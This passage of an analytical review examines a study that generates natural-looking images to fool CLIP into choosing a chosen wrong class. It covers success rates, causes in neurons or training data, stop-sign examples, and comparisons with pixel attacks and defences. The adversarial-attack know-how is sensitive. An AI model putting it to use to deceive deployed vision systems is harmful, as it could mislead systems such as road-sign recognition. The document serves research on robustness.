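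The dog → deer task accounts for almost half of the pipeline's successes. Without it, the mean falls from 9.7 to 6.5 successes per 100, still more than three times the best baseline's mean on the same four tasks.

### How reliable are the rates?

Gandelsman and colleagues describe their success rate as significantly higher than the baselines', but they report no statistical test. In three of the five tasks, the pipeline's average plus or minus one standard deviation overlaps the same range for a baseline: indirect effects for horse → automobile, similar words for bird → frog, and random neurons for ship → automobile. The consistent ranking across tasks is therefore better evidence for the method than the size of its lead in any one task.

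The number of successes must have varied widely between runs. If each run produced a whole number of successes, the average and standard deviation for bird → frog fit only two sets of results: 2, 9 and 13, or 3, 7 and 14. For ship → automobile, the possible sets are 1, 8 and 12, or 2, 6 and 13. The runs may have varied this much partly because the 100 images in each came from only ten descriptions. One description that happens to work well can add up to ten successes, so a run provides less independent evidence than images of 100 separate scenes would.

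By the same reasoning, the three dog → deer runs produced 22, 23 and 23 successes. Such close agreement is partly luck, and it makes the result look much more precise than it is. Even if every image had the same independent chance of fooling CLIP, the number of successes in a run of 100 would typically differ from the average by about four.

Filtering by hand also affects the count. Gandelsman and colleagues do not report how many images they removed, or whether the removed images still count towards the 100. If 30 images in a run were unusable and seven of the other 70 fooled CLIP, the rate would be 7% of the images generated but 10% of the usable ones. Some images may also have been hard to judge. For example, a dog → deer picture might have a vague shape with antlers in the background that may or may not be a deer. Most tasks had so few successes that a handful of such decisions could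 change the result noticeably. They do not mention independent raters, or whether the people filtering the images knew CLIP's answers.

CLIP also had only two labels to choose from. With all ten CIFAR-10 classes available, the target would have to outscore the true class and eight others, so the number of images labelled as the target could only stay the same or fall. The total number of errors could rise, because a spurious cue might make a third class score higher than the true one. The experiment does not show how large either effect would be.

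The researchers measured success on these five of CIFAR-10's 90 ordered class pairs and do not explain why they chose them. They also report no attack on a larger model such as ViT-L-14, where 100 neurons might capture less of the difference between two classes.

A low success rate mainly means that an attacker has to generate more images. At 9.7 successes per 100, each misleading image takes about ten attempts, and the attacker can test them all on a private copy of CLIP and discard the failures. Dog → deer takes four or five attempts per success, and ship → truck takes about 18. These figures do not measure how often CLIP fails in ordinary use, because the scenes were chosen to mislead it.

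### Heatmaps and traffic signs

Gandelsman and colleagues used heatmaps from their earlier work on CLIP to see which parts of a picture caused the error. The heatmaps divide the attention layers' direct contribution to the output among the image patches, then measure how far each patch pushes the output towards one class or the other. In the paper's examples, which include a picture for horse → automobile, the spurious objects contribute most to the target class's score and the object of the true class contributes least.

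This is evidence against the explanation that the text-to-image model drew the true object so badly that CLIP mistook it for the target. If that had happened, the badly drawn object itself should have favoured the target.

The heatmaps are limited evidence. They cover only a selection of the successful pictures, and because attention layers move information between patches, a patch's vector in the late layers may reflect things drawn elsewhere in the picture. A more direct test would be to remove the spurious object, leave the rest of the scene alone and see whether CLIP returns to the true class, but the paper reports no such test. Even a perfect heatmap would only locate the misleading object, not show whether the error came from overlapping concepts in a neuron or from things that often appeared together in the training data.

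The paper also includes pictures for other pairs of classes, such as traffic signs. Some make CLIP confuse a stop sign with a yield sign, and others involve a stop sign and a crossroad. The researchers give the description behind each picture and highlight the words from the neurons' lists. They give no success rates, so the pictures show that the attack can work on traffic signs but not how often it does.

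Gandelsman and colleagues mention the stop and yield signs when they warn that mass-produced adversarial images could harm systems that rely on neural networks. An attack on a real road would be harder than the one they tested. DeepFloyd IF generated the sign and its surroundings together in one image, from a single viewpoint. An attacker would have to place physical objects near an existing sign and fool a passing camera as the distance, angle and light changed.

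### Why most of the pictures fail

About nine in ten of the images did not fool CLIP. Gandelsman and colleagues describe several ways the pipeline can fail. LLaMA3 may be unable to combine many unrelated words into a coherent sentence, may leave out the true class, or may accidentally mention the target. DeepFloyd IF may not follow the description exactly and may leave out a crucial object. The pipeline also does not account for interactions between neurons.

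The researchers expect better language and image models to raise the success rate, and they should if many pictures fail because the spurious object is missing or unrecognisable. Better generators will help much less if most pictures match their descriptions and CLIP still classifies them correctly. They may also draw the true object more clearly, which would make CLIP's task easier. The published results do not separate badly drawn pictures from accurate ones that fail to fool CLIP, so it is hard to predict how far the rate could rise.

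Another way to get more successes is to use the classifier's outputs to guide the search. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, without using the classifier's internals. They wrote a template for pictures of animals with gaps for details such as colour, gesture, background, weather and viewing angle, then filled the gaps at random to make 20 prompts for each animal. They scored each prompt mainly by the share of its images that the classifier got wrong, with a small bonus for images that CLIP scored as similar to the right animal. A genetic algorithm then ran for up to eight generations, combining words from the better prompts, occasionally changing a word at random, and removing the worst prompt's words from the vocabulary.

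Images that Midjourney, a commercial text-to-image model, generated from the final prompts fooled a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet 84.7% of the time. Images from prompts with randomly chosen words fooled it 36.5% of the time, and images from plain requests for a picture of the animal fooled it 4.1% of the time. Words such as "foggy", "humid" and "stretching" in the prompts often led to errors.

The 84.7% can't be compared directly with the CLIP study's 9.7%, because Zhu and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success, while Gandelsman and colleagues counted only one particular wrong class. The classifiers and image generators also differed. The random baselines, at 36.5% and 0.6%, show how unequal the two tests were. The methods also find different kinds of weakness, since fog can make any animal harder to recognise, whereas the CLIP pipeline is designed to find things that favour a specific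 wrong answer. An attacker could combine the methods by giving the genetic algorithm words from the neurons' lists, but neither group tried this.

The results for plain prompts also show why each class needs its own baseline. ResNet-101 misclassified 29.2% of the plain pictures of dogs but none of the sheep. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because ImageNet has many more categories and photographs for some animals than for others. The CLIP study has no baseline with plain pictures, but its random-neuron baseline serves much the same purpose. That baseline produced only 0.3 successes per 100 for dog → deer, so a general difficulty in classifying generated dogs cannot explain the pipeline's 22.7 per 100.

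### Replications and related work since 2024

A short search in October 2026 found no independent replication of these success rates and no test of the pipeline on another version of CLIP, though such work may exist.

The closest follow-up that the search found looks for CLIP's semantic errors without generating images. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP's class token after the last layer. They used SAE features instead of neurons, partly because individual neurons are often polysemantic. To estimate how much a feature with activation $a_j$ contributes to the similarity $y$ between an image and a class name, they multiplied the activation by the rate at which the similarity changes with it:

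$$R_j\approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}.$$

For each ImageNet class, they first calculated each feature's usual contribution across the class's training photographs. They then took images that CLIP confidently but wrongly matched to the class, and looked for features that contributed far more than usual. A common threshold is three standard deviations above the feature's average. If a feature contributes 0.010 on average with a standard deviation of 0.002, the threshold is 0.016.

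Dreyer and colleagues inspected the flagged features by hand and counted more than 220 failure cases. They sorted these into ambiguous words such as "crane", compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", text in the image, and spurious visual correlations. The first two kinds come from the wording of the class name, so an attacker could exploit them without finding two concepts that share a neuron.

They also measured how well four sizes of CLIP, from ViT-B-32 to the much larger ViT-H-14, could tell true images of a class from misleading ones. Their measure was the chance that a randomly chosen true image scores higher than a randomly chosen misleading one. Larger models consistently did better, though they still made such errors. More detailed class descriptions also helped, especially when the misleading images contained writing.

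These results suggest that ViT-B-32 may be easier to fool than larger versions of CLIP, in which case the success rates that Gandelsman and colleagues report would be a poor guide to those versions. But Dreyer and colleagues tested every model on misleading images they had found, including 50 known artefacts from earlier research. An attacker would instead search the larger model's own neurons and choose cues to suit it, and nobody appears to have measured how well that works.

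An attacker who can't access a model's weights could look for spurious cues in a public model and hope that the same pictures fool the private one. Gong et al. (2026), in *Signal in the Noise*, found that something similar is possible with language models. They used interference patterns shared by two small models to influence larger ones, including a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, without access to the larger models' internals.

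Their experiments did not involve images, and the CLIP study reports success rates only for the model whose neurons supplied the words. The older copy-paste attacks give mixed evidence on whether such attacks work on other models. Mu and Andreas's blue water attack fooled several networks, but their igloo attack did not.

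## Does the error come from the neuron or from the training data?

A picture that fools CLIP shows that something in it raised the score of the wrong class, but not why CLIP linked that thing to the class. Suppose a yacht in a picture of a horse makes CLIP choose "automobile". Yachts and cars may share a neuron because the network has too few dimensions to represent every concept separately. Or CLIP may have learned the link from photographs of marinas with cars parked beside the boats. A yacht's windscreen and polished bodywork might also look enough like a car's to activate the same detector. For some classes, the link could instead come from a name with two meanings, such as "crane".

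A researcher could compare these explanations by showing the same picture to another model, rewording the class name or removing the neuron's contribution to the output.

| Explanation | Separately trained model | Reworded class name | Neuron's contribution removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated concepts compressed into one neuron | Error usually disappears | Error stays | Error disappears |
| Things that occur together in the training data | Error stays if the data are similar | Error stays | Error may stay, because other neurons can carry the same association |
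| Ambiguous class name | Error stays if the model also classifies by name | Error disappears | Error may stay, because the ambiguity is in the text |
| Visual likeness | Error stays even if the data differ | Error stays | Error may stay, because other neurons can detect the same shapes |

An error can come from both the neuron and the training data. Training determines which concepts share a neuron, so yachts and cars might share one because they appeared together in photographs. Removing that neuron would then correct the error even though the data had caused it. Removing a neuron can therefore show which part of the network carries an error, but not how that part came to respond to both concepts.

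### Do other models make the same mistake?

If separately trained models all make the same error, the most likely cause is something they have in common, such as similar training data. Mu and Andreas therefore attributed the blue-water error, which several networks made, to the training photographs. An error that only one model makes probably comes from that model, which is why they attributed the igloo error to their own ResNet-18.

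*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) compared CLIP with other models in this way, by adding random noise to a background feature in photographs of loggerheads, a species of sea turtle. CLIP's accuracy fell by 54 points, from 85% to 31%. Accuracy fell by 74 points in a ResNet-50, 35 in an EfficientNet and 31 in an ordinary vision transformer. Noise can lower accuracy wherever it is added, so the size of each drop is hard to interpret, but all four models seem to have relied on the same background.

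But separately trained models can also arrange their features in the same way, as some of Stevinson and colleagues' artificial networks did. So an error that appears in many models can still come from overlapping features inside each one.

Gong et al. found signs of this in real language models. They used SAEs to look for pairs of features with unrelated meanings but overlapping directions, and found many similar pairs across two small models. These pairs had a clear effect on larger models for some kinds of feature, such as place names, but not for several others. Interference between unrelated features is thus partly shared across language models, but nobody has established how far this is true of image models.

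Some of these seemingly unrelated pairs may be related. Gong et al. had two language models search 459,229 of the shared pairs for a hidden connection, such as a common cause or situation. At least one model found a plausible connection in 27.7% of them. In a stricter test, Gong et al. gave a language model two pairs that were equally similar in meaning, one with strong interference and one with much weaker interference, and had it choose the more closely related pair. It chose the one with strong interference 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. One shared pair connected Beethoven with frustration. Neither of the first two models found a relation, but Gong et al. suggest that texts about the composer may often mention suffering because he went deaf. If so, the overlap comes from the training data, even though it looks like an accident of compression.

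An error confined to one model is therefore more informative than one that transfers to other models, provided that the models learned from similar data and are about equally accurate. The CLIP study reports success rates only for ViT-B-32, so they don't show whether the errors transfer.

### Does a better class name remove the error?

Dreyer and colleagues offer the most direct evidence on wording. Their SAE has 30,000 components, of which at most 64 are active for any image. They labeled each component by averaging a second CLIP model's vectors for the images that activated it most, then finding the closest name among ImageNet's full list of some 21,000 categories. This produced 5,363 different labels for ViT-L-14, compared with fewer than 500 with principal components. These labels warrant caution because the top images for most components had little visual similarity to one another.

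To check that their attribution scores measured real influence, the researchers took 5,000 photographs from 100 classes and set the ten highest-scoring components of each to zero, one after another. The similarity between the image and its class name fell faster than when they removed active components at random. When they started with every component at zero and restored them in order of score, the similarity also recovered faster. These tests used photographs matched with their correct class names, so they don't show that removing a flagged component would correct an error.

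The search for failures used ViT-B-16 and found 78 cases involving compound nouns, 76 involving words with two meanings, 57 involving spurious visual correlations and 21 involving text in the image. The first two groups, about two-thirds of the cases, stemmed from the class name. Dreyer and colleagues then tried to improve the names by putting them into templates such as "an image of a …" or by using ImageNet's full class name, including the text after the first comma. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the chance that a true image of the class outscores a misleading one.

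| Source of the error | Templates | Full class name | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with two meanings | +2.0 | +13.5 | +15.1 |
| Compound nouns | −0.1 | +6.0 | +5.5 |
| Writing in the picture | +6.3 | +6.8 | +11.7 |
| Spurious correlations | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The standard errors are two to four points in the first three rows and about one point in the last. Fuller names clearly helped with ambiguous words and compound nouns, but had no measurable effect on spurious correlations. This result matches the predictions, but it can't distinguish learned correlations from concepts compressed into one neuron, because neither depends on the wording.

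Dreyer and colleagues also replaced the class names with linear classifiers, which learn a direction for each class from labelled photographs without using its name. CLIP with text prompts did much worse than the linear classifiers on ambiguous names and on pictures containing writing, but better on spurious correlations. The choice of test pictures may have exaggerated both differences. The researchers found the ambiguous cases by looking for pictures that misled CLIP when it used text prompts, which favours the linear classifiers. The test of spurious correlations included 50 artefacts previously found in ImageNet, which may favour the text prompts because the linear classifiers were trained on ImageNet photographs.

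A linear classifier can pick up a cue from its training photographs. Dreyer and colleagues, for example, trained one to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, using vectors from a version of CLIP adapted to skin images. Two of the most influential SAE components responded to red or pink backgrounds, which lowered the classifier's melanoma score. When they made the pictures redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

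### How shared words can look like shared concepts

Ambiguous words can also mislead researchers measuring superposition. If a neuron in a language model responds to "bank" in sentences about money and in sentences about rivers, it appears to combine two unrelated concepts, but it may just be responding to the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested this with 407 ambiguous words in nine language models with up to 70 billion parameters. They compared the neurons that respond to a word used in two senses with those that respond to two different words with the same meaning.

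In all nine models, a shared word produced more overlap than a shared meaning. In the largest model, neuron activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.117 for the same word in different senses and 0.076 for different words with the same sense. The problem persisted in SAEs, where between 18% and 36% of the features active on these words responded almost equally to both senses. In GPT-2, an SAE with four times as many features gave nearly the same result.

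The effect on existing counts of polysemantic neurons may still be modest. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard measure for GPT-2, they reclassified 6.5% to 10.4% of the neurons it had flagged. They call this a conservative lower bound, because the correction covers only the 50 neurons that most reliably detect each word.

CLIP's image neurons mostly respond to things in pictures, so the finding does not apply to them directly, but a similar confusion could arise when researchers describe those neurons with words. "Cirrus", one of the top words for neuron 2914, has a single text vector for both the cloud and the aircraft. If the neuron pushes towards that vector because of the aircraft, a picture with wispy clouds will probably not activate it. Ambiguous words in the lists could explain some of the pictures that failed to fool CLIP, but they are a poor explanation for those that succeeded.

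### Backgrounds and objects that occur together

CLIP uses the background of an image as evidence when it classifies an object. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports CLIP's accuracy on Waterbirds, a test that places birds against land or water. CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land. For land birds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water.

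Natural photographs provide less clear evidence. *SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimal, a collection that Wang and colleagues built in 2024 to expose weaknesses in CLIP models. It shows 45 kinds of animal in typical settings and in unusual ones, such as a polar bear on grass. According to *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), every CLIP model in the original benchmark does more than five points worse on the unusual settings. But two of the larger models had gaps of about ten and six points that hardly changed when a separate method isolated the animal from its surroundings, so the background can't be the only cause of those gaps.

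In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) looked for other causes of CLIP's errors. They grouped each picture's patches into regions, blocked CLIP's attention to one region at a time and measured how much the picture's similarity to a class name fell. They then compared the important regions with outlines of the main object. On ImageNet, they attributed 9.1% of CLIP's errors to the background and 46.6% to confusion between classes that look alike, such as two species of ape. On CounterAnimal, the shares were 6.7% and 60.4%. A language model judged which classes look alike, so the confusion figures depend on its judgement.

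These results make visual likeness a serious alternative to the shared-neuron explanation, at least for ordinary mistakes. But the remaining 44% or so of the ImageNet errors may be closer to semantic adversarial examples. In some of them, CLIP responded to a distracting object, such as a squirrel, instead of the labeled one.

Backgrounds mattered more when Agarwal and colleagues changed them deliberately. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 different settings. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, with almost no change for some classes and drops of more than 50 points for others. The editing may have distorted some of the objects, which would exaggerate the effect. Still, the two findings are compatible. Most photographs show things in their usual places, where relying on the setting rarely causes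 a mistake, but an attacker chooses unusual combinations.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured the effect of unusual combinations of objects. They counted how often pairs of words appeared in the same caption in LAION-400M, a public collection used to train versions of CLIP, and calculated each pair's pointwise mutual information:

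$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero when two words appear together as often as they would by chance. If each word appears in 1% of captions, they would appear together by chance in 0.01%. If 0.04% of captions contain both, the PMI is log 4.

Researchers generated about 200,000 pictures, each showing an ImageNet object alongside something else. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M was 14 percentage points more accurate on the 5% of pictures with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) than on the 5% with the lowest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97, which must describe averages over groups of pictures, since CLIP gets any single picture either right or wrong. Using a bigger model hardly helped, as the gap shrank only from 14.8 to 13.4 points across four sizes.

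The effect also appeared when Qu and Xie pasted a second object, scaled to at most a tenth of the image's size, into real ImageNet photographs. The gap was then 10 points and the correlation 0.75. An object that seldom appears with the true class can thus weaken CLIP's recognition of that class. The data explanation also requires the added object to raise the score of a particular wrong class. If CLIP learned from photographs of marinas to connect yachts with cars, for example, a yacht should raise the score of "automobile". Qu and Xie did not test this, because they compared the added object only with the correct class.

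### What can the CLIP study rule out?

Ambiguous class names probably didn't cause the main results of Gandelsman and colleagues, because names such as "horse", "frog" and "truck" have one obvious meaning in a photograph. Odd combinations of objects are not enough to explain the results either. Gandelsman and colleagues compared different ways of choosing the words for their pictures, and the equally cluttered scenes from the random-neuron baseline almost never fooled CLIP.

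The study gives weaker evidence against the idea that the errors come from associations learned from the training data. The similar-words baseline produced far fewer successes than the neurons did, even though it should have selected many words that often accompany the target class in captions, if those words have text vectors close to the target's. But similarity between text vectors only roughly indicates which words occur together, and the neurons may have supplied associations that the baseline missed. Counting how often each successful cue appears in captions with the true class and with the target would be a more direct check. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, but LAION-400M might serve as a substitute. Qu and Xie found that word counts from LAION-400M also predicted the accuracy of a question-answering model built on OpenAI's CLIP.

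The error could also come from visual likeness. The people who filtered the pictures removed those that contained the target, but they had no rule against objects that looked like it.

The largest gap is that Gandelsman and colleagues did not remove the shared neurons' contributions from the successful pictures to see whether CLIP returned to the true class. This test would be useful, but its result would need careful interpretation, because CLIP's output is largely a sum of contributions and removing any that favours the target reduces the target's lead. In the invented example of the cat and the elephant, the target led by 0.8 and the shared neuron contributed 1.6, so removing that contribution restores the label "cat". If a neuron unrelated to elephants had contributed 1.0, removing its contribution would also have restored the label.

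A more informative test would compare each picture with a copy that lacks the spurious object, and measure how much of the change in the target's lead comes through neurons that respond to both concepts. The researchers could calculate this from the second-order effects. Switching off the neurons would be a weaker test, because self-repair by later layers might preserve the error.

Even if the shared neurons accounted for most of the change, that would not explain why they respond to both concepts. To find out, someone would have to retrain CLIP without the photographs that show both. If the new model still made the error, those photographs could not be the cause.

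## How do these images differ from norm-bounded attacks?

A norm-bounded attack changes a photograph's pixel values slightly and leaves every object in place. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Under a common limit of ε = 8/255, each value can change by about 3% of the brightness range. With brightness measured from 0 to 1, changing every value by that much produces a total change with a Euclidean length of only about 12. Pasting in an object that covers a sixteenth of the image and changes each value there by 0.5 produces a length of about 48, and each of those changes is about sixteen times the limit. An image generated from scratch has no original to measure a change from.

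| | Norm-bounded attack | Picture made from CLIP's neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An existing image with a known label | Two class names |
| Limit on the change | A norm and a fixed ε | None |
| True label | The label of the original image | A person's judgement of each picture |
| Use of the model | Usually gradients for each image | Weights and sample activations once, to describe the neurons |
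| Success rate | Share of given images that the attacker can alter successfully within ε | Share of generated pictures that fool the model |

### Where the true label comes from

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, define both kinds of image formally. Let $o(x)$ be the label that people give to image $x$, $f(x)$ the classifier's label, and $\mathcal T$ a set of labelled test images. The norm-bounded examples are

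$$A_p=\{x \mid \exists x'\in\mathcal T:\ \|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon,\ f(x')=o(x')=o(x)\ne f(x)\},$$

and the unrestricted ones are

$$A_u=\{x \mid o(x)\neq f(x)\}.$$

Unrestricted adversarial examples include norm-bounded ones. An unrestricted example may have no labelled image nearby, so people have to supply its true label, $o(x)$. Song and colleagues showed each generated image to five paid workers and took the majority vote. On ordinary handwritten digits, this vote matched the official label 99.6% of the time.

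In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), Brown, Carlini and colleagues proposed a stricter rule for a contest in which attackers could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle. An attack would succeed only if the model confidently chose one of the two and every judge agreed that the picture unambiguously showed the other. Models could abstain on hard pictures but had to correctly classify at least 80% of a set of ordinary ones. Gandelsman and colleagues don't describe either kind of vote.

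### What the attacker needs from the model

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) follows the usual procedure for a pixel attack. Its targets are models that describe pictures in words by passing an image encoder's output to a language model. In one example, the attack made a model describe a military tank as an ambulance. The attack runs a picture of each through the encoder and measures the difference between the two outputs. It then calculates how each pixel value in the tank picture affects that difference, adjusts the values to reduce it, and limits each change to at most ε. After 50 rounds, the picture still looks like the same tank. The attacker has to repeat the whole process for each new picture.

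A person can see nothing in the altered picture that explains the label "ambulance". If CLIP labels a horse beside a yacht as an automobile, a person can at least point to the yacht as an explanation.

Some norm-bounded attacks need no new gradients for each image. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) used a public CLIP model to calculate a single faint pattern that an attacker can add to any photograph. They adjusted the pattern until adding it moved CLIP's image vector along the difference between the text vectors of the target class and the original class. Gandelsman and colleagues use the same kind of difference, $v$, to choose their neurons, but they look for things to draw that move the image vector along it, instead of adjusting brightness values.

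The pattern worked on classifiers that Xu and colleagues had never queried, with success rates of up to 99.4% on CIFAR-10 and 85.1% on ImageNet. So norm-bounded attacks are defined by the limit on the size of the change, and using gradients on each image is typical but not required.

### Other attacks without a size limit

The images made from CLIP's neurons are one kind of unrestricted adversarial example, and other kinds cause misclassification in very different ways. For example, Song and colleagues trained a generator that turns a class and a list of random numbers into an image. They then used the classifier's gradients to adjust the numbers until the classifier mislabelled the image, with a penalty to keep the image recognisable as the intended class.

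Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, used unaltered photographs. To build their collection, ImageNet-A, they downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet classes, discarded those that ResNet-50 classifiers recognised, and chose 7,500 clear ones by hand. For example, of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 fooled the classifiers. Limiting how often the same confusion could appear reduced these to 1,452, of which they kept 80.

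Hendrycks and colleagues searched through photographs and found that classifiers associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. The CLIP pipeline looks for similar spurious cues, but it starts from a chosen pair of classes, while a search through photographs finds whatever errors happen to exist.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*, keep the subject of a picture and vary its pose, viewpoint and background. The subject can be as specific as one particular corgi. They train a generator on pictures of it, then sample new images from

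$$p_{\text{adv}}(x)\propto p_{\text{vic}}(x)\,p_{\text{dis}}(x),$$

where $p_{\text{dis}}$ is high for images typical of the corgi and $p_{\text{vic}}$ is high for images that the classifier assigns to the target class. In the same notation, a norm-bounded attack has a $p_{\text{dis}}$ concentrated around one photograph. Covering many pictures of the corgi leaves more room for the two factors to overlap. Against a ResNet-50, the method succeeded in 97.82% of 780 attempts, compared with 59.23% for a version centred on a single image.

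An invisible pattern may still cause these errors. Zhang and colleagues say that changes of pose and background can conceal adversarial noise, and their images seldom worked on other models. Even with a selection rule that favoured strong attacks, the target class was among another network's top five answers for at most 11.54% of the images. Gandelsman and colleagues make their pictures without feedback from CLIP, so their search cannot build up a hidden pattern. Their pictures are therefore better evidence that recognisable objects caused the error.

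### Why the success rates are not comparable

Zini and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 pairs of photographs with a perturbation limit of ε = 0.05. The attack succeeded 2% to 41% of the time, depending on the model, when the goal was a description of one particular other image, and at least 93% of the time for all four models when any wrong description counted. The models, photographs and limit were the same in both cases, so the gap comes from the definition of success. Both rates also depend on the strictness of a second language model, which judged whether two descriptions meant the same thing.

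The success rate for generated pictures depends on how they were made and filtered, because someone who generates pictures can discard the ones that fail. A pixel attack is tested on a given photograph, so a failure on that photograph counts against it.

Some studies build this selection into the rate. Zhang and colleagues generated ten images for each attempt and kept the best. If every picture from the CLIP pipeline had an independent 9.7% chance of success, the best of ten would succeed with probability

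$$1-(1-0.097)^{10}\approx 0.64.$$

For dog → deer, the same calculation raises 22.7% to 92%. The real figures would probably be lower, because pictures from one description tend to succeed or fail together. CLIP also had only two labels to choose from, while the ResNet-50 had a thousand. Comparing 9.7% with 97.82% therefore doesn't show which attack is stronger.

### What adversarial training and certificates cover

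Adversarial training is the standard defence against norm-bounded attacks. For each training image, it searches for the most damaging change within the limit, then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to classify the altered image correctly:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|d\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+d),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) points out that whoever trains the model has to choose the norm and ε in advance. An attacker can then get round the defence with another norm or a larger change.

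A certified defence proves that no change of size ε or less can alter the model's answer for a given image. The images within that distance are called the ball around the original, and the proof does not apply outside it.

The invented cat and elephant example shows how little this helps. The cat picture is at (4, 1), and the nearest point where CLIP would switch to "dog" is 0.89 away, so a certificate with a radius of 0.89 in this two-dimensional space would be valid. Adding the elephant moves the picture by 2, which is outside that radius, so the certificate remains true even though CLIP now answers "dog". Real certificates measure distance between pixel values, but the logic is the same.

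Song and colleagues demonstrated this gap on handwritten digits. One certified network had a proof that changes of up to ε = 0.1 could cause errors on at most 5.8% of images. The team generated 1,000 digits of each class that this network misread, and people agreed that 88.8% showed the intended digit. The researchers stress that this does not break the certificate, which never covered such images.

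Adversarially trained networks did no better. The best published pixel attack on Mądry and colleagues' digit network succeeded 10.4% of the time, while generated digits succeeded 85.2% of the time. Song and colleagues warn that the two rates are not directly comparable, because the pixel attack had a size limit and could succeed with any wrong label.

One possible defense is to train the classifier on the generated images. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) reports that this quickly stopped Song and colleagues' attack, which uses a fixed generator, but failed against a generator that kept training against the classifier.

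### Does robustness to small changes carry over?

Adversarial training could still help in practice without a guarantee, but Gandelsman and colleagues report success rates only for an ordinary CLIP model, so there is no direct measurement for their pictures. Tests on other kinds of image give little reason to expect that it would help. Hosseini and Poovendran's hue shifts, for example, fooled an adversarially trained network almost as often as an ordinary one. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), which covers 48 networks trained against eight kinds of attack, reports that training against $\ell_\infty$ changes, the most popular defence, failed to generalise to different attacks.

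An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 2.17% of ImageNet-A's 7,500 photographs correctly, and an adversarially trained one classified 1.68%. Both scores are close to zero because Hendrycks and colleagues selected the photographs to fool this type of network. The test therefore could hardly show that adversarial training does harm, but it could have shown a benefit, since CutMix, a training method that pastes part of one image into another, reached 7.3%.

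Adversarial training gives CLIP only partial protection, even against norm-bounded attacks. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) reports results on CIFAR-10, whose class names Gandelsman and colleagues also used. Changes of at most 4/255 cut an ordinary CLIP's accuracy from 85.08% to 0.00%. The best of six adversarially fine-tuned versions kept 15.79% under attack, but its accuracy on unaltered images was lower than the original model's, at 71.45%.

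*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) attributes the protection to a large drop in the encoder's sensitivity to pixel-level changes, which also makes the encoder less expressive. A yacht is part of what an image shows rather than a pixel-level change, so a useful encoder has to respond to it. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), which tests classification, segmentation and question answering on naturally occurring difficult images, robust versions of CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. Their lower general accuracy may explain part of this.

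Adversarial training could even increase reliance on spurious cues. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied linear models with core features, which belong to the object, and spurious ones, which only accompany it. A simple case shows the mechanism. Suppose that one feature of each kind always equals the correct answer in the training data. A linear model then fits the data perfectly whenever its two weights, $w_c$ and $w_s$, add up to 1. An attacker who can change the features by a Euclidean length of ε can move the model's output by

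$$\varepsilon\sqrt{w_c^2+w_s^2}.$$

This is ε if the model uses only the core feature, but 0.71ε if it uses the core and spurious features equally. Training against the attack therefore shifts weight to the spurious feature.

Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the attacker can move the output by $\varepsilon(|w_c|+|w_s|)$, which stays the same however a fixed total weight is split between the core and spurious features, as long as both weights are positive. But if the spurious feature is twice as large as the core one, a weight of 0.5 on the spurious feature alone gives the right answer and halves the attacker's effect. This agrees with Moayeri and colleagues' general result that training with $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ limits increases reliance on spurious features, while training with an $\ell_\infty$ limit does so only when those features have a larger scale than the core ones.

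*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) reports that $\ell_\infty$ perturbations can also reduce reliance on spurious features when those features often accompany the label but do not dominate it. Theory therefore doesn't establish which effect would be stronger in CLIP, and measurements so far show no benefit on natural images.

### Are the pictures merely ambiguous?

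Surrounding a cat with an elephant and several other odd objects might make the picture too confusing to have a correct label, which could justify a model's uncertainty but not a confident answer of "dog". To apply the contest rule of Brown and colleagues, we can have judges choose between "cat", "dog" and "ambiguous or not obvious". Some judges might choose the last option if the cat is small or half hidden, and the picture would not count. But no judge has a reason to choose "dog", because neither animal in the picture is one.

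Confidence matters here because CLIP, unlike the models in the proposed contest, could not abstain. Gandelsman and colleagues count a success whenever the target scores higher, by any margin. They do not report the margins, so some of their successes may have been narrow enough that a more cautious classifier would have abstained.

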